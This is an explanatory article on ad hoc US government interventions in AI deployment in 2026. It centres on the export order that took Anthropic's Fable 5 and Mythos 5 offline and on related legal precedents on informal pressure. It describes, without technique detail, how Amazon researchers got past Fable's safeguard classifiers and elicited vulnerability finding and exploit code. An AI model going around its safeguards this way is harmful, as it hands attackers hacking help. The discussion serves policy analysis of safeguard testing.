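# Ad hoc government intervention in AI deployment

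## What counts as ad hoc intervention

An ad hoc government intervention in AI deployment is a government act that stops, delays or restricts a particular AI model without a published standard and procedure made for such cases. Officials can act through an order, a private letter or a telephone call. The practice drew wide attention in June 2026, when an export order from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Congress had passed no law on when an official may stop an AI model.

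Commentators who agree on little else describe these events in similar terms. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, criticized "ad hoc, deal-by-deal reactions". Axios, in *AI+ Government* (2026), described company-specific interventions with few published standards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* raised the concern that Washington might now revoke access to advanced models case by case.

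### The three marks

An intervention is ad hoc when it has all of these marks:

- No published standard. A developer could not have looked up beforehand what ability in a model, or what weakness in its protections, would bring the government in.
- A named target. Officials act against one company or one model, and not against a class of models that a rule describes.
- No set procedure. Nobody has settled in advance, in Bailey's words, "who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse".

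A standard that officials keep to themselves does not count as published. The Trump administration finished a framework for reviewing new models before release in August 2026, but a month later it had still not made the text public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who has access to the framework among the things outsiders do not know. Some developers have presumably read it, but nobody else can tell whether officials follow it.

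The June order was an ad hoc use of an old, general legal power against two models. It is a hard case for the definition because export controls have published regulations and an agency that has applied them for decades, so one could argue that Commerce simply used an existing power. But those regulations deal with what may leave the country and who may receive it, and Commerce had published nothing on how much misuse a model's protections must prevent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

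An ad hoc intervention is not necessarily unlawful or unwise. The left-leaning Center for American Progress criticizes the administration's conduct at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

### Licences, recalls, purchases and company decisions

Licensing requires developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model. It covers every developer in a class, and applicants can normally find out what to submit and what the test is. Critics of the events of 2026 often use the word anyway. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one, and Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, writes of an "ad hoc licensing regime". In July, CNBC reported that officials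 were choosing which organisations got early access to new models, in a story that ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration rejects the licensing description, and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approvals for private companies' releases. If the critics are right about the facts, developers carry the burden of a licence without its protections, because they have no criteria to meet, no deadline for an answer and no formal refusal to appeal against.

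The June shutdown was in effect a recall, because it withdrew a model that was already in use. But no recall statute covered it, because Congress has not written one for AI models. For cars, Congress has given the safety regulator the power to order a recall once it finds a safety defect, and the maker can contest that finding.

A government's decision not to buy an AI model is not an intervention in deployment, because the model stays on sale to everyone else. The distinction is less clear when officials use their buying power to punish a company. Since February 2026, the Pentagon has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label with consequences beyond the loss of one contract.

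A company may hold a model back for its own reasons, as Anthropic did in April 2026. OpenAI's limited launch in June is harder to classify because the company announced it itself and called it a short-term step. But OpenAI gave the government's request as the reason, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected publicly, writing, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The launch would have been open to all without the request, so the request was an ad hoc intervention, whether or not OpenAI was free to refuse.

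General promises by an industry fall outside the definition because they apply to all the signatories and don't stop any particular model. For example, the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). They agreed to set up internal monitoring teams, commission outside assessments and create independent board committees to receive the results. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding". In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

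### Models, safeguards and weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. A model that qualifies one year soon becomes ordinary as more capable models appear.

Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the model's design, and enough computing power, can run the model.

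Safeguards are the filters, refusals and monitoring that a developer adds to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. They are separate from the model itself. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as TechCentral explains, but Anthropic built Fable for the general public and lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos, which went to a restricted group.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It is universal if it works across a wide range of forbidden tasks, and narrow otherwise. The distinction matters in the June dispute. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but acknowledged that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow ones and that someone will probably find universal ones in time.

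How a company distributes a model determines what a government can do about it afterwards. Most leading American models run as a service. The weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company operates, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. If the developer shuts off the service, everyone loses access at once. Cutting off only some people is much harder, because the developer has to know who each user is. According to Bailey, an order about foreign nationals led to a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time.

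Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and copy them, run the model on private hardware, and try to remove its safeguards. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no one can withdraw a model released this way. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after the American shutdown. US officials tested the model but could not recall it. A government that intervenes after release can therefore reach only the developers that kept their weights private, who are also best placed to watch for misuse.

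### The US bodies involved

- The White House, meaning the president and the president's staff, can direct federal agencies and can ask companies to cooperate. In October 2026 Trump announced a new body to work on AI, the subject of CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.
- The Commerce Department oversees both export controls and the government's civilian testing of AI. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the June letter to Anthropic.
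- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce office that writes and enforces export rules and grants export licences. The June order was an "is informed" letter, according to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*: a private letter in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests models by agreement with their developers. It has no power to block one.
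- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides under an executive order of 2 June 2026 which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". The test is classified.
- The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for military use and can set conditions in its contracts.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the body with the most testing experience. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Its standing has nonetheless been insecure. In June, administration officials told the office to stop publishing its assessments, according to people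 familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It has since posted at least one, on GLM-5.2. The office now has a new name on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, because Trump ordered agencies in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

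### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Lawyers still accept the power as part of the office. The president can use an order to set agencies to work, change their priorities or tell them how to use powers they already have. The president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose a duty on a private company. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's order placing the country's steel mills under federal control, because Truman had tried to make law instead of carrying it out.

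The same limit applies to AI. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Trump could not lawfully have set up compulsory licensing of models by executive order without pointing to an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order he issued on 2 June, cites no particular statute and disclaims any such scheme. At least as important is a general clause near the end that preserves whatever authority the law already gives to a department. Commerce therefore kept its export powers, and used them against Anthropic ten days later.

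Executive orders are also easy to undo. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders* explains that Congress can override an order that rests on powers Congress delegated, but not one that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone. A new president can also withdraw a predecessor's orders. Trump withdrew Joe Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025. This ended a scheme under which the Commerce Department collected developers' results from tests of what their models could be made to do.

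### Why 2026 was the turning point

Until the spring of 2026 the administration mostly left AI developers alone. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, citing its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

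Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. It said it would need better safeguards before it could offer such models widely.

Anthropic was describing its own product. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, later blamed the June shutdown on "ridiculous fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Anthropic gave specific examples of flaws in open-source software and reported that the maintainers had fixed them, which outsiders can check.

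No American regulator could have made Anthropic hold the model back. Laws in California and New York require developers to disclose information about frontier models, but give no official the power to halt a release. Washington reacted to that gap quickly but not steadily. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that Mythos led the administration to end its hands-off approach, and that on 21 May Trump put off signing the resulting order because it might be "a blocker". On 26 May, 17 days before the order to Anthropic, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) predicted that without an orderly process the country would meet its first AI-driven cyber threat with "whatever a White House under immense political pressure can cook up in short order".

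### Dates, April to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits access to partners | Anthropic |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 21 May | Trump postpones signing an order on voluntary model review | Gold and Holmes |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary model review | White House |
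| 5 June | The White House issues a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11 | Just Security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Schneider |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic switches both off | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | TechCentral |
| 26 June | Anthropic announces that some US organisations may use Mythos 5 again | TechCentral |
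| 30 June | Commerce lifts the export controls on both Anthropic models | Rinehart |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | Center for American Progress |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that officials are choosing who gets early access to new models | ChinaTechNews |
| Early August | The administration finishes its review framework and does not publish it | Center for American Progress |
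| 29 September | AI company leaders sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Indian Defense News |
| Early October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | CBS News |
| 13 October | The review framework is still unpublished | Conner |
| 3 December | The White House and six companies set dates for internal controls and outside auditors | CNA |

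## How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were taken offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off, along with Mythos 5, on the night of Friday 12 June. The main events are documented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic letters dated 12, 26 and 30 June, which reporters saw and quoted. Anthropic published statements at the beginning and end of the episode, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about it before a House committee in July. The phone calls before the first letter are much less certain, because reporters learned of them mostly from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute.

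### The launch and the tests before it

When Anthropic launched the two models, it warned that without safeguards people could use Fable 5's hacking skills to do serious damage. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and stop Fable from answering them. If a classifier flagged a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, and reported that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had no filter for hacking, and at first it was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a restricted programme that began in April.

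According to Anthropic, its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for finding flaws, and more than 1,000 hours of their attempts produced no universal jailbreak. One outside partner asked Fable for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. The UK institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day, so it was already public that the safeguards could probably be beaten with enough effort.

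It is uncertain whether the US government cleared the launch, and every account that it did comes from Anthropic's side. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government "did not object". In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026), a person close to the company said that officials had approved the deployment. Demir (2026), relaying Axios' reporting, also wrote that the government had approved it. Not objecting is much weaker than approving, and it fits better with a review that the Associated Press (2026) noted was voluntary in its report on the shutdown. None of these accounts mentions a written clearance.

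### Amazon's report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud business. After the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic confirmed this in its 30 June statement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so attributing the report of the bypass to Amazon no longer depends on anonymous sources.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger AI-driven attacks posed to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and told him that the hacking abilities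 of other companies' frontier models worried him too.

Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a somewhat different account, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The two accounts are compatible if that request was the suggestion that Jassy call Bessent, but they give different impressions of whether Amazon volunteered the information or officials sought it.

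Other companies besides Amazon may have complained. Axios reported that at least five others had called officials by Friday morning, and three people familiar with the government's thinking gave Politico a similar account. Neither outlet named these companies or described what they had found. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. Asked in July about Jassy's reported role, Kessler neither confirmed nor denied it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026).

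Officials already distrusted Anthropic by then. The company had given the government a list of 111 organisations to receive access to Mythos, and the administration had approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Citing *The Washington Post*, Herrera and Nolan write that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when asked. SK Telecom, which other news outlets identified as the company, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

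The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before the shutdown, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If these reports are right, some officials had wanted export controls for a while, and Amazon's finding gave them an opportunity to impose them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning that the government saw Fable as a threat. That could also be true, because the White House's earlier threat concerned Mythos.

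### Friday 12 June

In the morning, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss Fable. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials told Politico that Amodei was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei at about noon, he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and Anthropic had offered other senior people in the meantime.

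An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at about 1 pm Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat and gave no further details. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also reports a 90-minute deadline, citing a person close to Anthropic. None of the officials quoted in these reports confirmed a deadline. One told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. That is hard to reconcile with a first call at 1 pm unless officials had been talking to someone else at Anthropic.

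Amodei then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a general way around the safeguards. He asked for more time and information, and did not promise to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official.

A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have run out at 2:30. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21, almost three hours later. Officials may have kept trying to persuade Amodei or needed the time to prepare the letter.

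The letter is much better documented than the calls. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice". Lutnick also explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

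Press accounts of Lutnick's reasons for the restrictions seem to conflict. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for them, while Reuters reported that he cited a risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The accounts probably differ because he named a type of risk recognised in the export rules but gave no further detail. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would make possible. Officials told Anthropic in conversation that they were concerned about the bypass.

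By about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable.

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's licence requirement covered foreign persons, wherever they were, and did not require Anthropic to cut off American citizens. The export rules define foreign persons as people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations not incorporated there. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country, though it is disputed whether using a model over the internet is a release. The requirement therefore covered a visiting researcher in Boston, a customer in Berlin and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

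To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to sort its users by nationality immediately, which it said it could not reliably do. A billing address shows roughly where a customer lives but not their citizenship, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong. Cutting off all users was the only way to be sure of complying that evening.

This explanation is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos, and could in principle have asked the American ones to keep their foreign staff from using it. That would have been difficult to arrange and check on a Friday night, and when Lutnick later restored some organisations' access to Mythos, he exempted their foreign employees too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests in passing that the total shutdown may also have served a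 political purpose. It offers no evidence for this, though the shutdown did make the order impossible for customers to ignore.

### The two accounts

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science council, published the fullest defence of the order on Saturday 13 June. Anthropic had published its own account the night before. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that Amodei had declined to fix it or withdraw the model. He did not name Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post.

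| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Anthropic had a choice | Officials begged for cooperation for hours and used export controls as a last resort (Politico, unnamed official) | Officials announced a 90-minute deadline and never asked for cooperation (Politico, unnamed person) |
| How Anthropic responded | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable (Sacks, public post) | The company immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it (Demir, unnamed source) |
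| How serious the bypass was | It opened a way to the hacking abilities of Mythos (Sacks, public post) | It was narrow, and exposed minor, known flaws that GPT-5.5 could also find (Anthropic, public statement) |
| What evidence officials had | The NSA looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had proof (Politico, unnamed official) | The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence (Anthropic, public statement) |
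| Whether China was a reason | Suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason (Semafor, one unnamed source) | Officials did not raise Chinese access when they discussed the bypass (Tom's Hardware, quoting a spokesperson) |

The Semafor report is Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

Sacks gave his account on the record, but it was second-hand. He said it was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, and Politico's list of officials on the calls does not include him. The officials who spoke to Politico described a chief executive who wanted more time and would not commit to a withdrawal, which is milder than a refusal to fix the problem.

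Anthropic's side has a weak point too, its claim that officials never asked for cooperation. This is hard to believe because there were three calls that afternoon, in which Amodei argued at length about whether the model should stay up. According to Axios' source, those conversations took place after officials had told Anthropic that the export rules were coming. The two sides may therefore disagree about the order of events, with officials remembering a request that Anthropic rejected and Anthropic remembering a threat that it tried to talk them out of. Only a record of the calls could settle this.

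### What the bypass showed

Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify vulnerabilities, which are software weaknesses that an attacker might use. In one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed this second result in its statement of 30 June. Its statement of 12 June had made the bypass sound more trivial. That statement mentioned only a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all already known, although Anthropic had by then reviewed a report that it took to be the basis of the order.

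Both statements nonetheless argued that other models could do the same. For the second statement, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration produced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. An attacker would have gained nothing from using Fable for these tasks. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the tests.

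Some outside specialists agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending their own systems ask every day, and that the government's response looked "way out of line" with what the report contained. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The letter shows what the profession thought of the order, but it adds little evidence about the bypass itself.

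The researchers' method might have been able to get more out of Fable than it did. Sacks argued roughly that the safeguards were all that separated the public from the abilities of Mythos, so any way through them was serious. An administration official similarly told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. On this view, the comparison with GPT-5.5 is irrelevant, because GPT-5.5 had no comparable abilities behind its safeguards.

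Anthropic's reply depends on how it had set its classifiers. They block plainly dangerous requests, such as requests to build a complete attack, but also ambiguous ones and many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls the probably harmless group a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can get the model to answer requests in the margin and still fail on anything dangerous. Anthropic maintains that Amazon's method did just that, and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

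To find out, someone would have to try the same method on much more dangerous tasks and count how often it works. Anthropic's statement gives its conclusion on this point but no figures. The officials who spoke to reporters described the NSA's check in one sentence, without technical detail. The published evidence therefore supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but does not show whether others could have obtained more.

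The government's own testers may have been closer to Anthropic's view than to Sacks'. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, and cited CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the order is harder to justify, though even strong safeguards can have a gap. Anthropic published this account on the day the government lifted the controls, when both sides had reason to be polite.

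### Two weeks of talks

At first it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. On the day of the shutdown, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic could do little to meet that condition. Sacks wrote the next day that the administration hoped to lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. By the following week, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can currently build.

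Amodei spent the first weekend on the phone trying to get the decision reversed. Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stopped without a result, but they soon resumed. On Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak was.

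*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter to Lutnick published by Rep. Liccardo's office, called the order a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry. On 23 June, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It is unknown how much the letter or the court filing affected the talks.

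Lutnick partly lifted the licence requirement in a second letter on Friday 26 June. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

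Mythos 5 came back first for users the government had approved, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which remained unavailable to the public. This order makes sense if the worry was about who might use the models. It was also close to the arrangement Anthropic itself had chosen for Mythos Preview in April.

### The terms on which the controls were lifted

The third letter, dated 30 June, went to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick had addressed the first letter to Amodei, and Brown had been among the executives negotiating with Lutnick in the last days of the dispute. Lutnick also announced the decision on X, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He withdrew the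 12 June controls entirely, citing a BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users.

In return Anthropic made several promises. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe the letter, which Bloomberg had viewed. Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" in the two models, and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future ones. It also agreed to report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments, published the same day, is longer:

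- It will give designated government bodies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the models and the safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its reports on malicious users before publication.
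- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will help the government and other developers to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear how much of this the government won through the shutdown. Anthropic had been testing models with federal agencies for nearly two years and had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals. The promises of staff and computing power look like the more substantial additions. The published descriptions mention no penalty for breaking a promise and no expiry date. The government's leverage is that it could send another letter. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not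 follow the path in the executive order.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal has four criteria:

1. how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can already do;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
4. how easily other people could find it.

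A scale of this kind would have given both sides something more definite to argue about on 12 June. But the first criterion matches the argument Anthropic was making that day. If the comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's bypass would score low on that criterion. A government worried about what else the same method might unlock would probably give more weight to the second criterion.

### Fable 5 after its return

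Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, first on its own services and then through the cloud companies. It had been offline for about 18 days.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic worked with the government to train to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable's answers in the remaining cases may lack the detail an attacker would need. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The speed of the repair is consistent with both Sacks's statement that the problem should be easy to solve and Anthropic's statement that it was narrow. But training the classifier took much longer than 90 minutes, so withdrawing the model was the only immediate remedy on 12 June.

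Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that Fable had become worse at coding and would not answer basic biology questions. Anthropic replied that it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate work more accurately in the coming weeks. The coding complaints match the change Anthropic had announced, but the biology complaints are harder to blame on the settlement, because Fable had been passing most biology questions to Opus 4.8 since its release.

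## When a government request becomes a demand

Officials say that on 12 June they asked Anthropic to cooperate, while people close to the company say the officials gave it an ultimatum. Whether the company could have refused matters more than what the request is called. An official with enough power over a company can get the effect of an order just by asking. American courts have dealt with this problem since the 1960s, mostly in cases about books, advocacy groups and social media posts.

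### Advice, requests, threats and orders

Officials can say four different kinds of thing to a company that is about to release a model:

- Advice is information or an opinion. An official who tells a developer that its safeguards have a gap, and stops there, is giving advice.
- A request is for a particular action, such as a delay. It is a genuine request only if the company can decline without officials using their powers against it.
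- A threat conveys that the government will harm the company if it refuses, for example by investigating it or restricting its exports.
- An order is a formal command under a legal power. The law attaches a penalty to disobedience, and the company can usually ask a court whether the official had the power.

In an informal demand, often called jawboning, officials pressure a company to act but issue no formal order. They usually word the demand as a request, so the wording rarely shows which it is. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) gives an example from the early 1960s, when critics accused President John F. Kennedy of jawboning steel companies. Kennedy threatened the companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to press them to keep an agreement not to raise prices.

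### When pressure becomes unlawful

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a commission that Rhode Island had set up to protect the morals of young people. The commission could review books, publicise its opinions and recommend prosecutions, but it could not ban a book. It got books withdrawn anyway by sending notices on official stationery to a wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18. The notices asked for the firm's cooperation or thanked it in advance, usually mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions, and said that the local police had the list too. A police officer then usually visited to ask what the firm had done about the listed books. Silverstein received at least 35 notices, and responded by refusing new orders for the books and collecting unsold copies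 from shops. The state's attorney general later conceded that several of them were not legally obscene.

The Court ruled against the commission by eight votes to one. Silverstein could legally have ignored the notices, but the justices accepted that he had not complied voluntarily, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. Their main objection was that the notices let the state remove books without proving obscenity at a criminal trial, as it would have had to do to punish a bookseller.

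The ruling still allows law enforcement officers to consult a distributor privately if they genuinely mean to help it obey a valid law, according to the long excerpt in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*. The one dissenter, Justice John Harlan, thought the commission only needed to tone down its letters. In his view, a distributor who disagreed with the commission could go to court, or ignore the notice and wait to be prosecuted.

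The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a regulator in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, and the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused her of pushing insurers to drop it. According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and raised a range of technical violations. She then allegedly told them that her department would be less interested in pursuing the violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and they agreed. An appeals court saw nothing unlawful in this. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, but all nine justices held that, if they were, Vullo had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

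A claimant must show conduct that a listener could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action made in order to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had been looking at four things, which the justices accepted as a useful guide:

1. the official's choice of words and tone;
2. whether the official has regulatory authority;
3. whether the listener took the message as a threat;
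4. whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

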